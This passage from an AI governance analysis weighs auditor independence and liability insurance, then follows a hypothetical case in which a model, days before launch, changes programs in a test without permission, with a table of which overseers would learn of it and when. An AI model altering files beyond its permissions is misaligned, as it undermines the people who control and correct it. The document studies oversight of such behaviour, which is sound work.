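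The study changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of assigning auditors to factories. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than determining whether a model is safe. Still, auditors from the same profession did much better work when the factory no longer chose them.

LawAI would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. The insurer would therefore want to hear bad news. But its losses stop at the policy limit, so, like shareholders, it would worry much less about catastrophic damage beyond what it could lose.

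### Two weeks before launch

A hypothetical case shows how these arrangements would work under time pressure. Suppose that in March 2027 a listed American developer is 14 days from launching a model. Its internal safety team finds that when the model is asked to repair one program in a test, it sometimes changes others without permission. Nobody has been hurt, and nothing has left the test environment. Management thinks the problem is minor and wants to go ahead with the launch.

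The company would probably not have to report this as an incident in California or New York, whose definitions leave out many near misses. The FRONTIER Act has a similar definition, but it counts any "loss of control", without requiring harm or defining the phrase. The safety team could argue that a model that ignores its permissions is out of control, while management could reply that the test contained it.

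The table applies to a company that has signed the White House Accord and the EU's Code of Practice. Day 0 is the day of the finding. The last three rows describe proposals.

| Who | How they would learn of it | When | What they could do before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Reports promised under the Accord | No deadline; day 0 if the watchdog can contact it directly | Delay the launch |
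| Trust like Anthropic's | No general right to the finding; notice of some board actions | Perhaps never | Urge its directors to object |
| Foundation committee like OpenAI's | Management's briefing on safety tests | Before day 14, if the briefing includes it | Halt the launch |
| Shareholders | A leak or a public announcement | Probably after launch | Almost nothing |
| California, New York and Illinois | The company's regular risk summary, or an employee | Possibly months later; day 0 from an employee | Ask questions, or threaten to sue if the company broke its own rules |
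| EU AI Office | The company's report on the model, or an employee | About day 14; day 0 from an employee | Demand information; it could restrict EU sales, but hardly in time |
| Government safety institute | A voluntary testing agreement | When the company chooses | Advise the company |
| Embedded evaluator | Staff or records, if its contract covers the subject | From day 0 | Warn the company, and publish within agreed limits |
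| Congress | An employee or the press | No set time | Write to the company or call a hearing |
| Verifier and Commerce under the FRONTIER Act | The verifier's access to staff and records, then its report | Commerce by about day 12 | Order another assessment; suspend the model only if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Standards body like FINRA | Its own tests before release | Before day 14, if the tests cover this behaviour | Possibly withhold approval |
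| Evaluator and Commerce under Anthropic's draft | The evaluator's report, compulsory only if a catastrophe is imminent | Within 72 hours of the evaluator's conclusion | Ask a judge to suspend the model |

Almost everyone who could learn of the problem on day 0 depends on an employee deciding to speak. Of the existing bodies, only the board committee and a foundation committee like OpenAI's could realistically stop the launch in time, and both may hear about the problem from managers who want to go ahead.

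Even the FRONTIER Act would be too slow in this case. Suppose the verifier hears about the test on day 2 and decides on day 5 that its last favourable report is no longer valid. It has until day 12 to tell Commerce and the developer. The developer then has seven days to say what it will do about the problem, which could take it to day 19, five days after the launch. The verifier's opinion on that answer could arrive as late as day 26. The faster emergency route probably wouldn't apply, because changing the wrong files in a test is far from an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

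Dividing the role might still work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could check the safety team's finding within a few days and take it to the board committee, which could delay the launch. This would combine the evaluator's expertise with the committee's authority, without waiting for the Commerce Department or a judge. But the evaluator would need a contract that allowed it to contact the committee directly, and the committee would still need a reason to disappoint managers and investors.

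ARI proposes a rule that would reduce the time pressure. If people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should stop until they resolve it. The company would then have to postpone the launch on day 14 if the finding was still in dispute, and managers would be the ones in a hurry for the overseers to answer. The rule would also let a mistaken or stubborn safety team hold up a harmless model, which could cost the company a great deal. One way to limit that cost would be to let the committee end the pause at any time, as long as it sent its written reasons and the team's finding to a regulator. The committee could still make the wrong decision, but it could no longer let the launch go ahead by doing nothing.
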